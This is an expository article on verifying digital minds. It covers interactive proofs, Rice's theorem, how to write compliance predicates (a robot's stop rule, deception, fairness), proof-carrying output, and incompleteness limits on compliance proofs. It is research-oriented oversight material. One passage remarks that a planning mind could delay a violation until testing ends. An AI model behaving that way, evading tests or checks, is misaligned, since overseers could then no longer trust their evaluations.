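# Interactive Proofs and Requiring a Digital Mind to Prove Its Own Compliance

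## The problem of checking what a computation will do

An interactive proof lets a party with little computing power test the claims of a far more powerful party. Computer scientists developed interactive proofs in the 1980s within complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. One proposed use is overseeing digital minds. An overseer would require a digital mind to prove that it follows a given rule, rather than inspecting the mind from outside.

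A digital mind is a mind, actual or hypothetical, that consists of a running computation. The term covers any advanced AI systems that are or become minds, and brain emulations, which would be programs that reproduce a brain's workings closely enough to think as it does. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether any present AI system has a mind, so digital minds may not exist yet. The mathematics applies to programs in general, whether or not they are minds.

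Suppose a checker has a digital mind's complete program, including every instruction and stored number, and can study it for as long as it takes. The checker wants to know whether the mind will ever break a rule against opening a certain safe. The checker can read everything, so the usual obstacles to judging a person, such as concealed motives, are absent. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes the remaining difficulty as computational rather than informational, because the checker has all the facts but still has to work out what follows from them.

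### Text and behaviour

Some questions about a program concern only its text, so a checker can answer them by reading the program to the end. One example is whether the program contains the instruction that opens the safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives another, whether a program's description uses at most 100 states. Sometimes the text is also enough to determine what the program will do. If the safe-opening instruction appears nowhere, and the program has no way of creating it later, the program will not open the safe. But a program that contains the instruction will not necessarily open the safe, because the instruction may be in a branch that the program never reaches.

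Rules of conduct usually concern behaviour. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a paper on the governance of software agents, gives the examples of an agent that calls only approved interfaces to other software and an agent that stays within its refund limit. Two programs with different code can behave identically, and a rule about behaviour has to treat them alike. Computer scientists call a property semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Any rule worth checking concerns a non-trivial property.

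A question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. It is semi-decidable if some procedure confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". Whether a program ever stops is semi-decidable, since one can run the program and wait. Pérez-Acle compares this to watching a kettle, where waiting can confirm that it boils but not that it never will.

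### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the central result about behavioural questions. In the modern version, φₓ is the function that program number x computes. The function is partial, because the program may run forever on some inputs and return nothing. Let P be a set of partial computable functions that contains at least one such function and leaves out at least one. Then no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether φₓ belongs to P. Rice's original version was about sets of numbers that a program can list one by one. He concluded that no general method extracts any information about such a set from the program that lists it.

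The proof rests on the older fact that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a procedure D existed, we could write a program G that takes the text of any program n and uses D to determine whether n halts when given its own text as input. G then does the opposite, looping forever if D outputs "halts" and stopping if D outputs "runs forever". When G runs on its own text, D's output about G is therefore wrong in either case, so D cannot exist.

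To get from halting to compliance, take any machine M and any input w, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Simulate M on w internally, doing nothing that anyone outside can see.
2. If the simulation halts, open the safe.

Writing this program is mechanical for any M. The program breaks the rule exactly when M halts on w. A procedure that decided compliance for every program would therefore decide halting for every machine, and no procedure can do that. So compliance with "never open the safe" is undecidable.

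The same argument works for any other non-trivial rule about behaviour. What step 2 should do depends on whether a program that idles forever, doing nothing visible, complies with the rule. If it does, step 2 imitates a program that breaks the rule. If it doesn't, as when the rule is to answer every customer, step 2 imitates a program that complies. Either way, a correct verdict on the new program would reveal whether M halts. Strictly, Rice's theorem concerns the function that a program computes, whereas opening a safe is something a program does along the way. Pérez-Acle gives a version of the theorem for rules about a program's visible actions.

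When a rule prohibits an action, such as opening a safe, violation is semi-decidable because one can run the program and watch for the action. Compliance is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could run the two confirming procedures side by side until one finished, which would decide a question known to be undecidable. For some other rules, neither violation nor compliance is semi-decidable. Pérez-Acle considers two of these, a confidentiality rule, under which a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds, and a response rule, under which every request must eventually get an answer. Under the response rule, no wait is long enough to confirm a violation, since a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer in the next minute, and answering one customer today is no evidence that the program will answer the next.

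### What remains checkable

Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs. A checker of one mind needs an answer only for that mind, and Rice remarked in the same paper that special methods will exist for particular functions. A yes-or-no question about a single fixed program is always decidable in the technical sense, because either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct procedure, but the hard part is knowing which one.

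Pérez-Acle's best example is a short, legible program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program complies if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A test run found no violation for any even number up to 2,000,004, but this does not prove that the program complies. A proof of the conjecture would, though it would not help with most other programs.

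A proof that no method can check every program does not show that a particular program cannot be checked. Gumbau Mezquita argues from Rice's theorem and related results that no one can build a general AI that algorithms can persistently certify as safe, but accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though perhaps only with prohibitive resources. The lasting obstacle, in this account, is what the system may turn itself into next.

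A designer can also restrict the class of programs. As an extreme example, Pérez-Acle gives two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which are all harmless and which a checker can recognize by their form. A more useful example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. It admits only programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Such restrictions can exclude many safe programs. In an exhaustive count of very small machines, Pérez-Acle found that the crude test "no forbidden action appears anywhere" admitted 71.9% of the compliant machines with three states, and only 47.3% of those with five.

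Whether a physical computer will ever open the safe is decidable in principle, because its memory is finite, but running it long enough to find out is impractical. A closed machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible configurations. If it runs for 2^m steps without opening the safe, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever without opening it. But 300 bits already give more configurations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and any plausible digital mind would need far more memory than that.

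Finally, a checker can be used to predict a bounded run, such as whether the program will open the safe within its first T steps. Running the program for T steps in a sandbox, an enclosure where its actions have no outside effect, answers the question. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker which is always right can do substantially better on every program. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and step limit, then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough to leave the program time to do this, the prediction is wrong. When Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, only the one that simulated the full run was right.

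Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. For the longest programs, with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe program of any length. These programs are tiny and drawn at random, so the rates don't carry over to anything like a mind. They do suggest that the difficulty comes from programs whose design delays the violation or defeats the checker. This isn't reassuring for digital minds, because a mind that can plan could also wait until a test is over.

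### Provers and verifiers

A checker working alone may need enormous effort to find the reason why a program complies, while checking a reason that someone else supplies may take little effort. The checker could therefore demand that the mind prove its own compliance.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, set out the arrangement in general form. The prover makes a claim and tries to convince the other party of it; the definition allows the prover unlimited computing power and assumes nothing about its honesty. The verifier checks the claim, and must finish in time that grows only as a polynomial in the length of the claim. The two exchange messages, both may toss coins, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. An interactive proof must offer two guarantees:

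- Completeness: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, with at most a tiny chance of failure.
- Soundness: whatever strategy a prover follows, the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small, stated probability.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know its program, as long as it can trust that its own coin flips are random. This makes interactive proofs attractive to anyone who has to deal with a mind too complicated to understand.

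A small protocol shows how this can work. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Take a star, in which one central point has lines to three others, and a path, in which four points form a chain. Both have four points and three lines, but no relabelling turns one into the other, because the star has a point with three lines and the path has none. With large graphs the difference can be very hard to spot. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave a protocol by which a prover can convince a verifier that two graphs are not isomorphic. In each round:

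1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random, and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover answers which of the two graphs it came from.
3. The verifier compares the answer with the coin, and rejects if they differ.

If the graphs differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power can always identify which, so the protocol is complete. If the graphs are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one is indistinguishable from a shuffled copy of the other. The message then reveals nothing about the coin flip, and even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, with a one-half chance of being right. The rounds are independent, so a cheater passes all k of them with probability at most 2^-k, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all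 the shuffled copies at once, which yields the same kind of bound.

The secrecy of the coin carries the whole argument: a prover that could see it would pass every round, true claim or false.

Graph isomorphism is decidable, since one can try every relabelling, but for 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. The protocol spares the verifier that work. As of 1991, nobody knew of a short written certificate that could replace the interaction, and later theorems extended the power of interaction much further. Rice's theorem still applies when the prover does the work, however, and some compliant programs will have no proof of their compliance.

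A rejection does not prove that the claim was false. Soundness limits the chance that a false claim is accepted, and completeness applies only when the prover is honest and powerful enough to carry out the protocol. A prover that is too weak, or that declines to answer, will fail even if its claim is true.

### Proofs about one run and proofs about every run

Requiring a digital mind to "prove its compliance" can mean two different things. An execution proof shows that one particular run followed a stated program, while a property proof shows that no run within a stated range breaks a rule.

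Suppose the agent's refund limit is $100. An execution proof might establish that on Tuesday, in response to a message, the agent's program ran exactly as written and paid out $40. The proof would not show whether a cleverly worded request on Wednesday could make the program pay $5,000. If one does, the agent can supply an equally valid execution proof for that run, because the program will again have run exactly as written. A property proof would establish that no message of up to, say, 10,000 characters can make the program pay more than $100.

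Rice's theorem explains why execution proofs and property proofs differ. An execution proof makes a claim about a finished run, which is decidable because anyone with enough time could repeat the run. The proof only saves the verifier that work. A property proof makes a claim about all possible runs, and no general procedure can decide such claims. It therefore needs a stated range, whether that is a time bound, a finite machine or a restricted language.

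Working tools exist for proving and checking properties, at least for modest systems. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) combines an interactive proof with a model checker, a program that determines whether a finite system meets a specification in all its possible behaviour. The solver first computes the answer. The verifier then checks the record of that computation, with logical formulas expressed as polynomials, by asking the prover for the polynomials' values at random points. In experiments, the chance of accepting a wrong answer never exceeded 2.54 in ten million. The verifier needed at most 3.6 seconds, while the prover was allowed up to 15 minutes.

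The verifier in iSMC checks a single run of the solver. The solver's answer concerns every run of the system under study, so a proof about the solver's run also serves as a proof about a property of that system. The method requires a solver that can decide the property. Czerner and colleagues have one because their systems are finite and their specifications are exact logical formulas.

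## Turning a rule of conduct into a provable predicate

A proof needs an exactly stated claim, but people usually write rules of conduct in ordinary words. Before a digital mind can prove that it follows a rule, someone has to replace the rule with a compliance predicate, a precise yes-or-no condition on a computation. This is easy for "pay no refund above $100" but takes more work for most rules.

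A software module might control a household robot and repeatedly decide whether to continue its current task, under the rule that it must stop when a person asks it to, unless a supervisor has approved continuing. Whoever writes the predicate for this rule has to specify what it ranges over, its vocabulary, its model of the environment, its time horizon and its exceptions.

A predicate over outputs alone would cover only the module's decisions to continue or stop. That isn't enough, because continuing is wrong only if someone has asked the module to stop. A predicate over the full trace, the ordered record of what the module received and did, can account for whether there was such a request and whether an approval came before or after it. A predicate over internal states could go further and forbid the module from planning ways to avoid requests, though whether an overseer may demand proofs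 about a mind's thoughts is also a moral question.

The rule's terms are harder to define than they look. A person can ask a robot to stop by pressing a button, by shouting "stop", or by remarking that the floor is clean enough. Whoever writes the predicate has to decide which of these count as requests, who counts as a supervisor, and whether a robot that finishes lowering a hot pan after such a request has "continued".

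The environment model contains the assumptions about everything outside the program. If the module receives requests through a microphone and a speech recognizer, a proof about the module assumes that both work. The time horizon determines how long a request stays in force and how many decisions the proof covers. Finally, the writer has to list the exceptions, such as supervisor approval and possibly cases where stopping halfway would injure someone.

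### A rule in three bits

Suppose the writer settles all this in the simplest way, with a predicate about one decision. The module receives three bits:

- x1 is 1 if a person has asked it to stop.
- x2 is 1 if a supervisor has approved continuing.
- x3 is 1 if the task is urgent.

The rule becomes "never continue when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0". Let a = x1(1 − x2), which is 1 exactly when someone has asked the module to stop and no supervisor has approved continuing. Suppose the module is programmed to continue when x3(1 − a) = 1, meaning the task is urgent and a = 0. The module violates the rule if it continues when a = 1, so a violation occurs when a(1 − a)x3 = 1.

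| x1 | x2 | x3 | a | Continues: x3(1 − a) | Violation: a(1 − a)x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column contains only zeros. Since a is always 0 or 1, either a or 1 − a is zero, so their product is zero. This argument is a property proof because it covers every input the module can receive. A module that continues whenever the task is urgent would instead have the violation formula a·x3, which equals 1 when a person has asked it to stop, no supervisor has approved continuing, and the task is urgent.

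Listing all eight cases would be more direct than using arithmetic, but a module with 300 input bits has far too many cases to list. Proof systems such as iSMC work with polynomials of this kind.

### Never, eventually, and rules that compare runs

Like the ban on opening the safe, the stopping rule is a safety rule, meaning that it forbids something from ever happening. A finite record can therefore show a violation. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system can satisfy every safety rule by doing nothing, so a module that never continues any task would satisfy the stopping rule.

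To rule out such a module, the writer needs a liveness rule, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the robot eventually finishes every task that nobody has asked it to stop". No finite record can show a violation of this rule, because the robot could still finish later. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal definition and proves that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In practice, a writer can often avoid liveness by setting a deadline. "Finish within an hour" is a safety rule, because a record of the floor still dirty after 61 minutes proves a violation.

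Some rules are about more than one run. Take "the answer must not depend on a person's race", applied to a program that decides on loans. If the program refuses a loan to a Black applicant, the record of that run doesn't show whether race made a difference. To find out, one has to compare it with a run on an application that is identical except for race. For a program f whose output depends only on its input, the predicate is:

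For all applications u and v that differ at most in race, f(u) = f(v).

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for such conditions in 2008. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if each of the system's runs belongs to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's runs belongs to it. The examples in *Hyperproperties* include mean response time, which can't be calculated from a single run, and noninterference, the family of confidentiality rules that includes the earlier one about two secrets. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds robustness and rules about what a system's users can learn.

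An execution proof for one run cannot establish a rule of this kind, but a prover can treat two copies of the program as one larger program, feed them the two applications, and prove that their outputs always match. Whoever writes the rule must still decide what counts as depending on race, because a program that never reads the race field automatically satisfies the predicate above, even if it relies on postcodes that correlate closely with race.

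### "Do not deceive"

The stopping rule could be reduced to three bits because each of its terms had a workable substitute. "Do not deceive" is much harder to reduce, and the difficulty affects every choice the writer makes.

A predicate for deception would have to cover internal states as well as outputs, because a false statement may be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the speaker believed. Whoever writes the predicate would have to specify which states of a digital mind are beliefs and which are intentions. The environment model would have to include the listener, since deceiving someone means giving them a false belief. The time horizon is unclear because the listener may draw the false conclusion a week later. The rule also has many exceptions, including fiction, bluffing at cards and surprise parties.

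*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes two of these problems for a chatbot that must never misinform. Its developers can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, so they don't know whose minds to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead when someone presents it out of context, so checking that each item is true isn't enough to show that the chatbot complies.

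Parts of the rule do have exact versions. "Never state an account balance that differs from the ledger" is a good predicate, and a bank's agent could prove that it complies. The agent could still mislead a customer by reporting only the accounts that are doing well. Some proof protocols allow another option, which is to leave the term undefined and have the verifier consult a human judge.

### Do two coders write the same predicate?

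Different people may write different predicates for the same rule, even one with a long legal history. Governments and researchers have been translating statutes into code, an effort called "rules as code", and two groups have measured the results.

*Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) reported the first results of an experiment in coding provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, and *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) gave the full account. Three legally trained research assistants independently coded the same provisions, with up to seven and a half hours a week each for the work. They used Turnip, a language of if-then rules in which one rule can override another and a conclusion can be an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. A coder first defines basic terms, called atoms, and then combines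 them into rules.

In the first week, the coders coded four exceptions to copyright infringement: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. Before the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of atoms, then separately coded the sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers measured similarity as the number of items two coders shared, divided by the average number of items in their two files. They also repeated the comparison after cleaning up the files, for instance by standardizing tense and capital letters and repairing rules that wouldn't run.

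| Average similarity between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The low figures overstate how much the coders disagreed about the law, because the program compared strings of text. One coder used a single atom for the purpose of "research or study", where another used eight narrower ones. A rule can also be worded differently in two files and still give the same result in every case.

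But coding differences that look stylistic can change the result. One section gives copyright owners an exclusive right over certain commercial rentals of works "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule with the condition that the work is not a computer program. Another wrote a general rule granting the right, a second rule denying it for computer programs, and a statement that the second overrides the first. Witt and colleagues accept both versions as technically sound, but in the logic behind Turnip, a rule applies only when someone has established its conditions. If nobody has established whether the work is a computer program, the first version gives no right and the second gives one by default. The coders therefore made different choices, perhaps unintentionally, about who bears the burden of proof.

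The experiment had only three participants, who coded different sections in the two weeks, so the effect of the meeting is uncertain. The results still suggest that people who must write compatible predicates should agree on terms first, but that agreement won't be enough. Witt and colleagues found that some difficulties, such as facts that remain uncertain until a case arises, cannot be overcome in advance. They also cite robodebt, an automated Australian welfare system, as an example of the harm coding errors can do. Legal errors in the system led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe and resulted in a settlement worth more than $1.8 billion.

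Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, tested whether coded rules give the right outcomes. They trained 23 jurists and seven other people, kept the fourteen who coded the practice material correctly, and had each code seven Italian legal texts of 673 to 2,344 characters. The coders then translated short stories about legal cases into the same logic. A separate group ran the stories through an automated reasoner and compared its conclusions with those the jurists expected. Errors averaged 6%, and coding took about two hours per page of 1,800 characters.

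Cristani and colleagues are too generous in concluding that legal coding is reliable, because the coders in their test had passed a selection process and helped one another correct their work. The same people also coded both the laws and the stories, and the researchers acknowledge that the error rate would have been higher if different people had coded each.

The participants disagreed where the law requires someone to weigh circumstances against each other. In one story, a man poisons his brother with arsenic after years of abuse. Italian law punishes homicide with at least 21 years in prison, and with life if the killer used poison or premeditated the act. The participants reached contradictory conclusions. One argued that the abuse amounted to provocation, which could offset the use of poison but not the premeditation. By contrast, when a customer in another story agrees by telephone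 to buy a set of knives if they pass her test, everyone classified this as a sale.

The most useful number for a proof requirement would be how often two coders' predicates produce different verdicts on the same facts. Text similarity and average error rates do not measure this directly.

### Norms for a care robot

Statutes at least give the coder a text. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, start from principles such as respect for autonomy and propose a five-stage process:

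1. List what the agent can sense and do.
2. Work with lawyers, ethicists, users and others to turn the principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. Check the rules for conflicts, redundancies and gaps.
4. Build the rules into the agent's training and into guardrails that constrain its actions.
5. Verify that the agent complies.

If a stage fails and going back to an earlier one doesn't help, the developers cancel the agent.

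The running example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. A rule has a trigger, a response, usually a deadline, and sometimes exceptions. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, except that it must not call during those four minutes if the user does not assent. Assent stands in for autonomy because the robot can detect whether someone says yes.

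Automated checks found two faults in these rules. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then goes off, one rule requires a call that the other forbids. Shortening the ban to one minute resolves this conflict. The second fault is worse because an unconscious person cannot assent, so the ban stops the robot from calling for help when the person needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by applying the ban only when the user is responsive, which means the robot also needs a way to detect responsiveness.

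When Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for the corrected rule, they write that it blocks the call unless the user assents, but they omit the responsiveness condition. Taken literally, that guardrail would again block the call when the user is unconscious.

The checker found the second fault because the developers had also specified the robot's purpose. An automated tool can compare a rule with a stated purpose, but it can't supply a purpose that nobody wrote down. Determining when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient is an open problem, according to Calinescu and colleagues.

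Once the rules are exact, verification can be very effective. In one candidate design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it responded to a fall. The verifier produced a step-by-step run in which the call for help came after the four-minute deadline.

### Proof-carrying output

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes proof-carrying output for cases in which an exact predicate is available. An AI system returns each answer with a machine-checkable proof. A named authority publishes a decidable predicate φ over signed inputs and AI outputs. Calling an input x and an output y φ-compliant means only that φ(x, y) = 1.

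Before acting on an answer, the person or organization using it has independent validators check the proof and records a commitment in an append-only ledger. The commitment is a short string that fixes the query, specification, output, proof, validator version and time without revealing them. The user reveals the proof only in an audit, and cannot later deny or alter what the decision was based on.

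Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax computation, autonomous vehicle compliance, and recommendation transparency. They limit the scheme to predicates written in either first-order logic with bounded quantification or signal temporal logic over a finite period. In the first, "for all" ranges over a limited collection. The second describes how measured quantities change over time. The scheme therefore can't handle rules that require something to happen "eventually" but set no deadline.

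They also exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of inputs, and the correctness of the specification. If a taxpayer signs a false statement of income, the system can still produce a flawless proof that the tax is right for that income. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which describes a similar pipeline for patent law, warns that verified computation on wrong inputs can certify a wrong conclusion "with mathematical precision". Excluding the correctness of the specification leaves the coders' disagreements unresolved, and excluding prose leaves out most of what "do not deceive" covers.

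The scheme avoids the obstacle of Rice's theorem because a proof of φ-compliance concerns one input and one output, and the verifier doesn't need to know how the mind reached the output. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a related design, in which an agent supplies an action and a short certificate that the action satisfies a fixed policy. The agent's developers can build it however they like. If the surrounding system carries out only certified actions, no action that breaks the policy takes effect, even though nobody has proved anything about the agent's behaviour in general.

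This works for rules about single actions, such as the refund limit, but not for the rule about race, because a predicate on one applicant's form and one decision contains no information about how the program would have treated an otherwise identical applicant of another race.

### Can specifications be written at all?

An article in Communications of the ACM calls specification "the Achilles' heel of formal verification", the use of mathematics to prove properties of programs and other systems. People in the field disagree about how much this weakness limits the use of formal verification for safety.

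*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does verification research, distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. A verified version of a major compiler would be expensive, but engineers know how to make one. They wouldn't know what to prove about a web browser, because there is no coherent account of what a browser should do. According to the essay, good specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They also tend to describe behaviour at a clear boundary, have the agreement of users and designers, and change little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of operating systems fit this description, but most other software doesn't.

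The essay's main evidence is the PDF format, which has a maintained standard and many implementations. PDF readers try to repair faulty files, because users blame the reader when a file won't open, and each reader repairs them differently. The company Galois could not classify most files in a large collection as good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification didn't match what existing readers do or settle what they should do. A rule such as "behave honestly" is unlikely to be easier to specify than a file format with a published standard. Using AI to produce proofs easily would not help, because proofs don't determine what a specification should require.

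Dickson adds that even a good specification covers only a model of the world. Engineers formally verified the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. This guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods.

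Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI system's outputs against a safety specification and a model of the world. Ammann defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a specification doesn't need to capture everything people value. It can mark certain states of the world as off limits and err on the side of caution. The model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, "the temperature stays below 50" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the temperature. In Ammann's virus example, predicting how ill a virus will make someone is hopeless, but one could reject any virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell. Ammann accepts that this would also reject some useful gene therapies.

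Ammann argues that guarantees over short time horizons can be enough. A powerful controller can run a system as long as a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety. The verifier then needs to check only a few steps ahead, and it hands control to the backup before recovery becomes impossible.

Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson criticizes, says in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems for verification from the start. Another commenter replies that this helps with what a program itself does, such as never running two motors in opposite directions, but not with the harm it might cause elsewhere. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every such bug or forbid the program from affecting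 anything at all.

Ammann and Dickson agree more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Ammann agrees that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable, because natural language is too open, and recommends the approach for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dickson expects verification to keep improving particular components. They disagree about how many important rules have a cautious substitute that still leaves the system useful.

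A cautious substitute has to forbid everything the original rule forbids, and may forbid more. A plausible substitute exists for viruses, since a virus has to enter a cell to do damage. One for deception is hard to find, because almost any true sentence can mislead someone in some setting, so a predicate that excluded every deceptive message would exclude nearly all messages. The stopping rule falls between these two cases. Its writer can set x1 to 1 whenever the robot hears anything that might be a request to stop. The robot will then sometimes stop because of a voice on the radio, but it is much less likely to ignore a real request.

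## Theorems on undecidability and the demand for proof

Checking that each step of a proof is valid is decidable, so Rice's theorem does not prevent a checker from verifying a mind's proof that it complies with a rule. The difficulty for the mind is in producing the proof, because it may comply and still have none to offer.

### Compliant programs without proofs

A formal theory consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a rule. Let T be a theory whose axioms and rules a program can recognize, so that a program can check any proposed proof line by line and always finish. Assume also that T includes basic arithmetic and is sound, meaning that everything provable in T is true. The usual candidate is the standard version of set theory, in which mathematicians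 can carry out nearly all their work.

The programs for which T contains a proof of the statement "this program never opens the safe" form a semi-decidable set. To confirm that a program belongs to it, one can check every string of symbols in order of length until one of them is the proof. But the programs that never open the safe do not form a semi-decidable set, so the two sets differ. Since T is sound, every program with a proof complies, so some programs must comply without having a proof in T.

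A search for proofs of compliance misses infinitely many compliant programs. If it missed only a thousand, one could add them as special cases, and the search would then confirm every compliant program, which no procedure can do. A stronger theory doesn't help, because the argument works for any sound theory whose proofs a program can check. More sophisticated protocols don't remove the limit either. Provers that share entangled quantum particles can in theory convince a weak verifier that a program halts, but they can't convince it that a program runs forever in every case where that is true.

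Whether every compliant program has a proof of its compliance depends on the rule. If a program takes no input and the rule is "ring the bell at least once", the record of its run up to the first ring is a proof, so every compliant program has one. Prohibitions are different because no finite part of a run shows that the forbidden act will never happen.

### A mind that searches for a contradiction

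The argument so far shows that some compliant programs have no proof of their compliance, but it doesn't identify one. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) provides an example. A theory is consistent if it cannot prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of the kind described here cannot prove its own consistency.

Suppose a digital mind keeps a household's accounts and, in its spare moments, does the following:

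1. Write down the next string of symbols, in order of length.
2. Check whether the string is a proof in T that 0 = 1.
3. If it is, open the safe. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Nothing else in the mind's program can open the safe. The mind therefore complies exactly when T is consistent, and this equivalence is simple enough to prove in T. If there were also a proof in T that the mind complies, there would be a proof in T that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem excludes. T is sound and therefore consistent, so the mind will search forever and never open the safe, but it cannot prove this in T.

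The search takes only a few lines of code, and anyone can see what it does. An overseer who certifies minds with T must believe that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including "this mind complies" for every mind. So the overseer has as much reason to believe that this mind complies as to believe any of the certificates, but must still reject the mind for lack of a proof.

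Adding "T is consistent" as an axiom gives a larger theory, T₁, which has a short proof that the mind complies. But T₁ cannot prove the compliance of a second mind that searches T₁ for a contradiction instead. Adding the consistency of T₁ gives T₂, which has the same problem with a third mind that searches T₂. Even with infinitely many such axioms added at once, Gödel's theorem applies to the resulting theory as long as a program can recognize all the axioms.

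Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply the same reasoning to an AI system that checks programs and may answer "don't know". They call the system accurate if it never gives a false answer, and trusted by a group of people if the group assumes it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

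For a rule against entering harmful states, the troublesome program runs the checker on itself. If the output is "harmless", the program enters a harmful state, and otherwise it stops. An accurate checker can't output "harmless", because that would make the output false. The program therefore stops and is harmless. People who trust the checker can use this argument to prove that the program is harmless, but the checker can never output that result. This version assumes that the checker always finishes and enters no harmful states of its own. Similarly, any checker that gives probabilities accurate to within 0.25 must abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

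The theorem makes people seem cleverer than they are. They succeed only because they assume the checker is accurate, a premise the checker itself lacks. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that adding this premise would produce a different checker, which a new program would defeat. The human proof is also only as reliable as the assumption behind it, which may be wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they mention the standard objection to older arguments for its superiority, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. For an overseer, the result means there will sometimes be good grounds, which the official checker cannot accept, for thinking a mind harmless.

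### How long a proof can be

A mind's compliance may be provable only by a very long proof. If an overseer required a program of n characters to come with a proof of at most 2^n characters, some minds whose compliance is provable would have no proof short enough. The same is true of any other limit that a computer can calculate from the program's length, however fast the limit grows.

To see why, call the limit f(n) and write a program D that knows its own text. (Any program can contain instructions for reconstructing its own text, so this is allowed.) D does the following:

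1. Work out its own length n and the limit f(n).
2. Check every string of up to f(n) characters to see whether it is a proof in T that D never opens the safe.
3. Open the safe if one of them is. Otherwise, shut down.

If D found a proof, it would open the safe, and T would have proved something false. Since T is sound, D finds no proof and shuts down. So D complies, and T can prove it, because a complete record of D's run shows that D stopped without opening the safe. But every proof that D complies must be longer than f(n), or D would have found it.

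An overseer who enforces the limit will therefore reject some minds that could prove their compliance with more space. The overseer also can't compute how long to wait before concluding that no proof exists. However, D was constructed only to defeat the limit, so it is weak evidence about how long proofs are for ordinary programs.

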